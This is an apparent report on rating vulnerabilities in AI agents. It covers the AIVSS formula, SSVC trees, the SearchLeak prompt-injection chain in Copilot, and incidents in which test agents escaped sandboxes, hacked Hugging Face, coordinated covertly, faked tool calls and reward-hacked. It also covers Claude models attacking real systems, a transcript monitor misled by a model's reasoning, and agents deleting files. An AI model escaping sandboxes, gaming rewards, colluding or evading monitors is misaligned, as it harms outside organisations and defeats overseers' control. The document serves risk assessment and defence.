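"10 − base" is the distance from the base score to the top of the scale, and the agent's features raise the score by part of that distance. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection that is validated and consistently enforceable.

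One of OWASP's examples is a flaw with a base score of 2.1. An attacker talks to a long-running online assistant and gradually shifts its goal, so that it gives inaccurate answers without setting off any alarm. OWASP gives the assistant 6.5 points. For comparison, suppose the same flaw exists in a simple chat tool that keeps no memory and gets only half a point each for language, non-determinism and opacity. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the scores are:

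| Setting | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat tool, factor sum 1.5 | 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.15 × 0.97 | 3.2 (low) |
| Agent, factor sum 6.5 | 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 | 7.1 (high) |
| Agent with strong mitigation | 7.08 × 0.67 | 4.7 (medium) |

The flaw has the same base score in both settings, but its rating rises two grades, from low to high, when it moves from a chat tool to an agent. If nobody had yet shown that the attack worked, the threat multiplier of 0.5 would lower the unprotected agent's score to 4.7, the same as with strong mitigation.

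When the added points far exceed the base score, as they do here, OWASP advises teams to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. They can limit its autonomy or tools, shorten its memory, or add human oversight. Teams can choose among these by checking which factors contributed most. In this example, removing tools would not lower the score, because OWASP gave the assistant no points for tools. The team could lower the factor sum to 5 and the score to 5.9 by stopping the assistant from changing its own goals and limiting its memory to a single session, which still counts for half a point. To get back to a low rating, the team would have to bring the sum down to 2.

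The advice is often sensible, but the formula exaggerates the case for it because, when the base score is low, the result depends mostly on the agent and very little on the flaw. If a partial fix reduced the base score from 2.1 to 0.1, the agent would still score 6.3, and so would any other trivial flaw with the same factor sum.

### Weaknesses in the formula

Because all ten factors have the same weight, the score can rank flaws in the wrong order. A hypothetical payment agent that can spend money without approval would get full points for autonomy, tools and language, and half a point each for non-determinism and opacity, for a total of 4. With the same base score of 2.1, its flaw would score 5.2, or medium, which is lower than the 7.1 for OWASP's assistant, which can only mislead people.

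An assessor could argue for a higher base score for the payment agent, because the flaw now affects the payment system too. OWASP does tell assessors to count damage to every system the agent can reach through its tools and through other agents. But then the same connection raises the score twice, once in the base score and again in the factors. In its example of tool misuse, OWASP gives damage to other systems the highest grade because the agent is linked to internal development tools. The same link also adds a full point for tools and another for connections to other agents.

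In that example the double counting makes little difference. The base score is already 9.4, so each extra point adds only about 0.06. At a base score of 5, each extra point adds almost 0.5, enough to move a flaw near a boundary into a different grade.

Adding points is also a poor way to represent supervision. In the expected-harm formula, removing a reviewer can multiply the harm by 10 or by 1,000, depending on what share of errors the reviewer caught. In AIVSS, moving from constant human approval to full autonomy adds at most 0.77 points to a flaw with a base score of 2.1, however good the reviewer was.

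The mitigation factor can also push a score below its base, which OWASP describes as the "baseline risk floor", because the formula multiplies the whole sum, including the base, by that factor. The tool-misuse example has a base of 9.4 and scores 9.9 without protection, but 6.6 with strong mitigation. Strong mitigation limits any score to 6.7 (10 × 0.67), so no flaw with strong mitigation can be rated high, however much damage it would do if the protection failed.

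Good protection can reasonably lower a score, and a filter that stops nearly every attack reduces the risk by far more than a third. But comparing the 6.6 with an ordinary CVSS base score means comparing a protected system with an unprotected one, and OWASP warns against comparing the two kinds of score directly. It calls the 0.67 a provisional value that it will adjust as organisations report how well their mitigations work. It explains the default threat multiplier of 0.97 chiefly by how easily attackers can reuse a demonstrated attack, but gives no data for that number either.

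*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf with signed authorisations. It scores each of 48 threats separately for every system design in which the threat could occur, which is what a re-rating requires. One threat is the reuse of an authorisation, which a single agent can do only one payment at a time but a group of agents can do for many payments at once.

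Aviv and colleagues used AIVSS version 0.5, which averages the base score and the factor sum before applying the threat multiplier. With a base of 8.9, the reuse threat scored 6.3 for the single agent and 6.7 for the group. Putting the same numbers into the version 0.8 formula gives 9.3 and 9.4, though these results are approximate because the two versions define one of the ten factors differently. The newer formula raises the threat from medium to critical, whereas going from a single agent to a group doesn't change its grade under either formula. A team that compares an old AIVSS score with a new one needs to check the version before concluding that the risk has grown.

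Version 0.8 also moves most scores towards the top of the scale. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the base scores are one low, three medium, three high and three critical, while the final scores are three high and seven critical. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, so they aren't a typical sample, but a team that treats everything above 7 as urgent would have ten urgent flaws.

### How consistently people score

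A change in a score means little if two assessors, or the same assessor on two days, would score the same flaw differently. Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of their participants to score the same flaws again nine months later, and 68% of them changed at least one severity grade. Each person had scored about four flaws, so if the changes were independent, each flaw had roughly a one-in-four chance of getting a different grade with no change in context. When a flaw goes from medium to high, the assessor should therefore check which answers changed before attributing the difference to the new deployment.

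The inconsistency had more to do with CVSS itself than with the assessors' experience or knowledge of the documentation, so training would probably solve only part of the problem. User interaction was one of the fields that people answered inconsistently. The survey used version 3.1, and version 4.0 has changed some of the fields. Although 85% of the participants found CVSS inconsistent, 80% considered it useful.

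The user-interaction value in OWASP's own example is doubtful. OWASP treats the attacker's conversation with the assistant as required user interaction, which contributes to the low base score of 2.1. But CVSS counts only interaction by someone other than the attacker, and this attack doesn't seem to need anyone else. Without that requirement, the base score would be higher, and the flaw might not have been rated low in the first place.

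AIVSS adds ten judgements to those in CVSS. If an assessor rated the assistant half a point lower on any one factor, its score would fall from 7.1 to 6.7 and its grade from high to medium. OWASP tells users to ignore differences within a grade but act on those that cross a boundary, so this half-point matters.

The one test of agreement on AIVSS is encouraging. Aviv and colleagues had eight experts grade the severity of threats, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the reference grade. Average agreement between pairs of experts was 92.3%. But only 8 of the 48 threats reached the high grade in any design. If most of the others were medium, experts could often agree on the grade while disagreeing about the factors behind it. The test also used version 0.5, so it doesn't show how well people would agree with each other when using the new formula.

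### Decision trees instead of scores

Even a consistent score doesn't settle what to do about a flaw. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) points out that CVSS doesn't recommend an action, and that an arbitrary cutoff is of little help when many flaws exceed it. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the number with a decision tree, in which an assessor answers a short series of questions to reach a decision. The trees differ between stakeholders, so a supplier and its customer can reach different decisions about the same flaw without either being wrong.

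A minimal tree for prompt injection, invented here for illustration, might look like this:

| Question | Chat tool | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider's text reach the model? | Yes, if a user pastes it in | Yes, in any invoice |
| Can the model act on it before anyone can stop it? | No | Yes |
| Would the damage be large or hard to undo? | No need to ask | Yes |
| Decision | Fix in a normal update | Act now |

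AIVSS also ranks the payment agent above the chat tool, but with the same base score of 2.1 it rates the agent only medium. In a tree, one decisive fact can determine the rating, whereas in a sum several less important features can outweigh it, as they did when OWASP's assistant scored higher than the payment agent. The tree's answers also record why the flaw was tolerable in the chat tool. If the company later lets the chat tool send emails by itself, an engineer can see that the second answer has changed.

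People can disagree about yes-or-no questions too, but finding the answer they disagree on is easier than comparing two totals. A bigger drawback is that a tree discards quantities. A reviewer who misses 1 error in 10 and one who misses 1 in 1,000 might both count as able to stop the model in time, so the team has to decide beforehand how good a reviewer must be to qualify.

OWASP is working on SSVC trees for AI agents and intends teams to use them with AIVSS. It also wants teams to reassess an agent whenever they add a tool, a model, a memory store or another agent, and to look for risks they would miss by assessing each component separately.

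## Defects that are harmless apart and dangerous together

Teams usually use severity scores and decision trees to grade one defect at a time. A team can grade every known defect correctly this way and still miss a disaster that happens only when three of them combine.

Suppose an outsider can steal data only by getting an instruction past a filter and then getting the data out past a network rule, and both safeguards have a small hole. One engineer rates the filter's defect as minor because the network rule would stop any theft. Another rates the network rule's defect as minor because the filter would block the instruction. Each rating assumes a deployment in which the other safeguard works, and the other defect makes that assumption false.

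Nobody can check every combination of defects. Forty known defects form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Checking the triples at ten minutes each would take one engineer about 41 weeks of full-time work, and a forty-first defect would add 780 more triples.

### Starting from a bad outcome

It is much quicker to work backwards from the harm:

1. Name an outcome the organisation could not accept, such as a stranger reading employees' email.
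2. List everything that must be true for it to happen.
3. For each requirement, ask which known defects could supply it, and which normal features could.
4. If something can supply every requirement, rate those defects together, by the harm of the whole outcome.

Safety engineers often draw the requirements for a harmful outcome as a diagram called a fault tree. If the outcome has three requirements, the team checks each of 40 defects against each requirement. That takes 120 fairly simple checks, instead of 9,880 hard ones for every possible combination of three defects. Suppose four defects could meet the first requirement, three the second and five the third. These form 60 dangerous combinations, which the team can eliminate without listing them by fixing the three defects that meet the second requirement. Fixing four of the five that meet the third would leave 12 combinations.

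Random faults rarely coincide. Three independent defects that each appear once in 1,000 uses will appear together only once in a billion. Engineers sometimes dismiss combinations for this reason, which can be right for random faults. But an attacker who knows about all three defects can trigger them together every time, and an AI agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task may find them one after another.

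The method covers only outcomes someone has thought of and defects someone has found. Even if no known defect supplies a requirement, the team should write down which barrier blocks it and what would happen if that barrier failed.

### SearchLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the enterprise search in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An employee who clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address could lose emails, meeting details and company files to an outsider. The attack chained a form of prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws, both of long-familiar types. Working backwards from the theft gives this list:

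| What the theft required | What supplied it |
|---|---|
| An outsider's instruction reaches Copilot | Copilot obeyed text contained in the link |
| Copilot can read private data | That is its normal job |
| Copilot's answer makes the browser send a request | The page briefly displayed the raw answer before a safeguard made it harmless |
| The request carries the data to the outsider | A Microsoft service that the page trusted passed it on |

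The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, except that the route for sending data out is split into two steps. Varonis wrote that each flaw "might seem manageable" alone, and explained why the attack would fail if any one were missing. The second row isn't a defect, so even a review of every pair and triple of defects in a bug tracker would have left it out.

SearchLeak shows how three flaws can be combined, but it is weaker evidence that Microsoft misjudged them, because Varonis doesn't say whether Microsoft had known about the flaws and accepted them. However, Varonis had already used the same kind of injection against the consumer version of Copilot, and was surprised that it worked in the enterprise version, which can reach a company's files as well as personal data.

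Even the complete chain was hard to score. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated it critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*, the two assessments differed on whether the attack needed user interaction.

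### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access.

OpenAI describes in its technical report how agents found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They used login details that people had left exposed online, together with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data were unaffected.

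OpenAI also brought in outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

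### Reward hacking as a tolerated defect

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. AI developers call this reward hacking: getting a high score in a way the trainers or testers did not intend. OpenAI has studied it for a decade and says every current frontier language model does it.

Developers had reasons to tolerate some cheating. In a sandbox, it mostly makes a score unreliable or teaches the model a bad habit. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, and that most cheating consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of the code. It also points out that users often want an agent to find shortcuts, so trainers can't simply punish every shortcut.

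But when OpenAI later reviewed the models' chain of thought, the text in which they reason before acting, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page offered no way to do so. The agent took control of its own test machine, changed the time and received a reward. Rewarding this behavior trains a model to get around restrictions.

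OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes learned to contact each other through unofficial channels. During one training run, the overall rate of such contact stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, rose sharply, which anyone tracking only the overall rate would have missed.

### What reward hacking combined with

The outcome-first list for the intrusion looks like this. The last column is partly inference, since OpenAI doesn't give a reason for every choice.

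| What the intrusion required | What supplied it | Why it seemed acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A reason to go outside the task | Reward hacking, and tasks with no honest solution | Cheating in a sandbox only spoils a score |
| Enough effort to find a way | Persistence, and very large budgets for reasoning | Hard tasks need both |
| A way to pool discoveries | A shared software repository that did not keep the agents' activity separate | Agents need to install software |
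| No safeguard that blocks an attack | Safety classifiers switched off, and only brief, general instructions | The test was meant to measure full ability |
| A way out of the sandbox | Flaws in the repository that nobody had known about | Nobody had rated them |
| Nobody stops it in time | Monitoring that concentrated on agents doing OpenAI's own coding | The sandbox was supposed to contain the tests |

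The unsolvable tasks were an accident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever answered correctly in OpenAI's tests. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. If that estimate is right, models had already produced "correct" answers to at least 70 tasks that nobody could solve as intended.

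OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. These abilities are valuable, and developers would not list them as defects. But persistence made the problem worse, because the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and find the message board.

Pooling discoveries can matter more than any one agent's skill. Suppose an attack takes four discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making any given one. An agent working alone would make all four only once in a trillion attempts. If 1,200 agents share what they find, the group needs just one agent to make each discovery:

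chance of success = (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰)⁴ ≈ 0.24

That is about one in four. The figures are invented and assume that agents search independently, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a similarly able agent probably could not have reached alone, however long it ran. A team that tested agents one by one would have seen little of this danger.

The missing safeguards also had a large effect. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running its models with the software and instructions used in its products could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. A trigger rate measured on the products could therefore have underestimated the rate in the tests by a factor of 100.

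Several conditions had to coincide for the incident to happen, and OpenAI calls it "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the flaws in the repository were new, but most of the other conditions were permanent features of the tests. The unsolvable tasks were in every full run of ExploitGym, OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to persist, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack.

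### The signs that OpenAI saw

OpenAI reconstructed much of the agents' activity only afterwards. The table is limited to what its staff noticed before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders found that ExploitGym agents were using the repository as a message board and a stepping stone into the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
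| 5 July | The repository had crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, blocked the flaw, told its developer and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. This merges two events, because the only explicit decision to let a test continue came a month later. The basic criticism is still valid, and OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signs.

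The responders in June knew about most of the combination. Agents were communicating and moving through the network during a hacking test. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. Perhaps they thought the test was meant to produce such activity, as long as it stayed inside OpenAI.

In July, responders treated the problem as a flaw in the repository and quickly fixed it, but that flaw was only one item on the list. When the tests resumed, they still had the unsolvable tasks, the persistent models, the reduced safeguards and a shared repository with other unknown flaws. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. The research model had also been in training while the earlier board existed, so it may have retained some of what it learned there.

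Knowledge of the signs was spread across the company. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June. It also says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team would look for a vulnerability to fix, and an alignment team for a model that misbehaves. The danger came from the two together, and apparently nobody was responsible for rating the combination. OpenAI has since begun to define which signs staff must escalate and who decides.

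Schedule pressure may have contributed. According to a *New York Times* report that Marcus (2026) quotes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, two employees had emailed executives months earlier to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The *Times* saw messages and spoke to unnamed workers. The warning was about monitoring in general, so it doesn't explain the decision of 27 June, but it suggests that the gap in monitoring was a known risk.

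OpenAI's own account isn't enough to determine whether the company rated these signs properly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it includes no reasoning by employees and almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words. The employees' reasoning is the more serious omission for this question.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the attack. The attack began to fade early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, suddenly stopped running, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to find out whether its data were affected. After another alert, it found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, a week after the attack had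 ended.

### Where METR and Redwood differ from OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover the earlier warning signs or OpenAI's response, so they neither confirm nor contradict that part of OpenAI's account.

Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers.

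If Wijk and colleagues are right, better protection of the answers would have made little difference, and removing the unsolvable tasks would have helped more. Better protection would remove much of the incentive if agents sought only solutions.

Wijk and colleagues also report that agents altered records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, all of which appeared to the investigators to be small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records. If they refer to the same records, a supervisor who relies on transcripts is less likely to catch an attack than OpenAI's account implies.

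The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, partly because they were inclined to help their peers. An engineer who counted on the other agents to object would have been relying on a safeguard with the same weakness, just as Ariane's engineers did with their second navigation unit.

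These findings have limits too. OpenAI could redact the text, though the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They noticed it often adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and could not rule out that it misled them.

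### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published 30 July 2026). It found a fourth in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information.

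| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Failed against the fictional target, then attacked a real company with a nearly identical name in four separate runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down, searched for others and broke into a real company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company |
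| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, tried eight times to abandon the task, then broke into an outside system |

The same outside partner built all four exercises. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. They also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents more on how the tests were set up and run than on the models' alignment. Its models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken out. They had pursued only the task they were given, and Anthropic thought they had arguably been reasonable to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat reassured that the most recent of the three models had stopped by itself. Even then, it said that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have.

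In September, Anthropic changed its mind and described the behaviour as misaligned in two ways. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, which Anthropic called biased reasoning, and they were reckless because they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

### The evidence for each diagnosis

Anthropic published its July diagnosis a week after the review began, and relied heavily on what the models had written in their reasoning. The company later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. For the second analysis, researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs, often after editing what the models saw.

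When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence by itself, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers then added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route.

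The July example also became less reassuring. When researchers restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. It might have stopped later in the other runs, but the original outcome may well have been lucky.

Good evidence still supports the operational diagnosis. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. Clearer instructions would probably also have helped. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of restarted runs. That fell to 23% after researchers added a notice prohibiting access, and to zero after a direct message from the operator. When the research model could give up without penalty, it did so every time, soon after losing its target.

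However, instructions affected Mythos 5 only briefly. It stopped immediately in 90% of runs when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old.

An open connection and a reckless model were both necessary, so each diagnosis correctly identifies a cause, but the two affect severity ratings differently. If the misconfiguration explains everything, engineers can repair the test environment and leave the models' ratings unchanged. If the models are reckless, they carry the defect into every deployment, and each deployment needs a new rating. The September evidence supports re-rating the models, though Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack.

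The company already knew about both defects and had reported milder cases, such as Mythos Preview searching for user credentials. In September it effectively re-rated the defects, writing that the incidents had "changed our view of how severe the consequences" of these failures could be.

An earlier decision may have made the defect worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Staff suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and they found the version trained without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks it was a mistake to leave those tasks out.

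Mixed signs about whether a setting was real or simulated might have done little harm alone, as might a task with no permitted solution. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that combined the two, so the tests could hardly have shown the danger.

### Re-enacting the incidents

Anthropic then built simulations of its own incidents and of the attack on Hugging Face:

| Simulation | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
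|---|---|---|---|
| Took a severely harmful action in a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to leave the sandbox during coding and data work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attacked a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models all faced the same kinds of scenario, but their results differed, which is further evidence that the environment alone isn't to blame. The second row shows that the problem also occurs outside hacking exercises.

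The percentages are a poor guide to real deployments because the simulation software actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run of the first simulation, the model also treated the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently, which should help because both diagnoses so far are Anthropic's own.

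The third simulation comes closest to testing a combination. It contained an impossible task, a shared software repository and a message board with notes from other agents, and the researchers made the exploits easy so that the result would depend on willingness. Claude Opus 4.8 never attacked, but a variant that Anthropic had trained in settings that encouraged reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs. In this setting, the other conditions did not lead to attacks until the researchers added a strong habit of cheating. The uncertainty range of about 26% to 52% implies roughly 50 runs. If the ordinary models had as many, the 3/n rule would rule out only attack rates above about 6%, and a 6% rate would still be far too high for a test with tens of thousands of agents.

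Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the original incidents and found another dangerous combination. One monitor, a model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning in the transcript led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

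## Deciding whether to fix, restrict or accept

When a re-rating shows that a defect has become serious, the team can lower one of the terms in the expected-harm formula, accept the harm that remains, or give up the reuse.

| Choice | In its favour | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the defect | Helps in every deployment, including ones nobody has planned yet | The fix may bring new errors, and in a trained model the old error often becomes rarer without disappearing |
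| Reduce authority | Limits the harm whatever causes the error | It blocks useful work, so users switch the limit off or the agent finds a way round it |
| Add a check | Quick to add, and leaves the component as it was | People tire, and automatic checks have gaps of their own |
| Make actions reversible | Works even if nobody spots the error in time to stop it | Nobody can undo a leak, and somebody still has to notice a loss before the backup expires |
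| Release in stages | Brings out real failures while few people use the product | A small trial can easily miss a rare error |
| Accept the risk, with a named signatory | Gives one person a reason to ask questions | The signatory may lack information or be in a hurry |
| Refuse the reuse | Removes this risk entirely | The replacement may have defects that nobody has found yet |

Removing a defect takes the least work when engineers notice it early. In February 2026, staff at Anthropic saw that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its training rewards. They discarded three days of training and restarted from a version that didn't do this (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A company that buys a finished model can't restart its training. It can report the defect to the supplier, but until a fix arrives it has to choose another option from the table.

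### A coding agent with delete rights

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to clear old build files. The agent runs 20,000 commands a day and picks the wrong folder in 1 of every 5,000. At first it only lists folders for an engineer to delete, so a mistake adds a useless line to the list, and the team grades the defect as minor. The company then lets the agent delete the folders itself, and the same error rate causes 4 wrong deletions a day.

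If a better model made a tenth as many mistakes, the company would still lose a folder every two or three days. The company could instead have a person confirm each deletion. A reviewer who caught 95% of the current model's mistakes would let through 0.2 a day, or one every five days. A tired reviewer who caught only 60% would let through 1.6 a day, eight times as many.

The workload makes the lower figure more believable. 20,000 confirmations at five seconds each take almost 28 hours, so the company would need four full-time reviewers, each checking 5,000 commands a day to find one mistake.

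Restorable deletion needs no reviewers. The system moves each deleted folder into storage for 30 days, where its owner can restore it. If owners notice 98% of the missing folders in time, the company permanently loses 0.08 folders a day, or about one every 12 days. It also has to pay for storage and about four restores a day. If owners notice only 90%, the loss rises to 0.4 folders a day, which is more than with attentive reviewers but much less than with tired ones.

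### How carefully people review agents' actions

Recent evidence suggests that even 60% may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 13.6%, the invented company would lose 3.5 folders a day, only slightly fewer than with no reviewers.

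The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But real users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a command, or because people have opinions about plans. A team that wants useful human review could therefore try asking people to review a few whole tasks instead of hundreds of steps.

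Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not check its actions as closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample isn't representative and the answers are self-reported, but the gap matters when re-rating a defect. A wrong deletion may leave no trace in the code, so a team can't rely on thorough code reviews to catch it.

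Anthropic's answer is to check commands with a classifier, a model that sorts them into safe and risky. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic reports that it blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused 6 that it allowed. Based on these counts, using both checks would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands. People refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of the 116 that the classifier missed, so the two checks tended to fail on the same commands.

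The 89% applies to obvious dangers. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never went through the classifier. The test seems to predate improvements that Anthropic made in the summer of 2026, so the classifier may miss fewer now. But a command that deletes the wrong folder looks just like one that deletes the right folder, so the invented defect is closer to the ambiguous cases.

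| Safeguard in the deletion example | Share of mistakes caught or repaired | Folders lost per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4 |
| Attentive reviewers (invented) | 95% | 0.2 |
| Tired reviewers (invented) | 60% | 1.6 |
| Reviewers like Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3.5 |
| Classifier, obvious dangers | 89% | 0.4 |
| Classifier, ambiguous requests | 19% | 3.2 |
| Restorable deletion (invented) | 98% | 0.08 |

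Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Although people did badly in the study, reviewing three important changes a week is a different job from answering hundreds of requests. For example, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the classifier approve everything for his own code, but goes back to reviewing each step when the agent's work touches other teams.

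### Limits, backups and what they can't repair

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code. Of the losses with a reported outcome, 40% were partly or wholly permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so these percentages probably overstate how often agents' mistakes are this serious.

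The reports also show how limits on authority fail. When a rule blocked an agent's built-in delete tool, the agent could still delete files with an ordinary shell command. Filters on shell commands have a similar weakness, because there are many ways to delete a file. A limit is more reliable if the file system enforces it, since the agent can't get round it by choosing a different command. Users also remove limits. One switched off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

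Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what has changed after each command. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, though the user could still reject them. An agent that chose the wrong folder would probably miss its mistake too, because it would think the folder was the right one. The user would then have to spot the mistake in a list of changed files, which is easier than judging 20,000 commands but still depends on a person checking.

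Undoing an action doesn't help once a secret has leaked. In 17% of the harmful cases, agents had exposed secrets such as passwords and access keys. The file system asks the user before an agent can read a file that contains such secrets. A team can therefore reserve its reviewers' attention for the few actions that nobody can reverse.

### Trying it on a few people first

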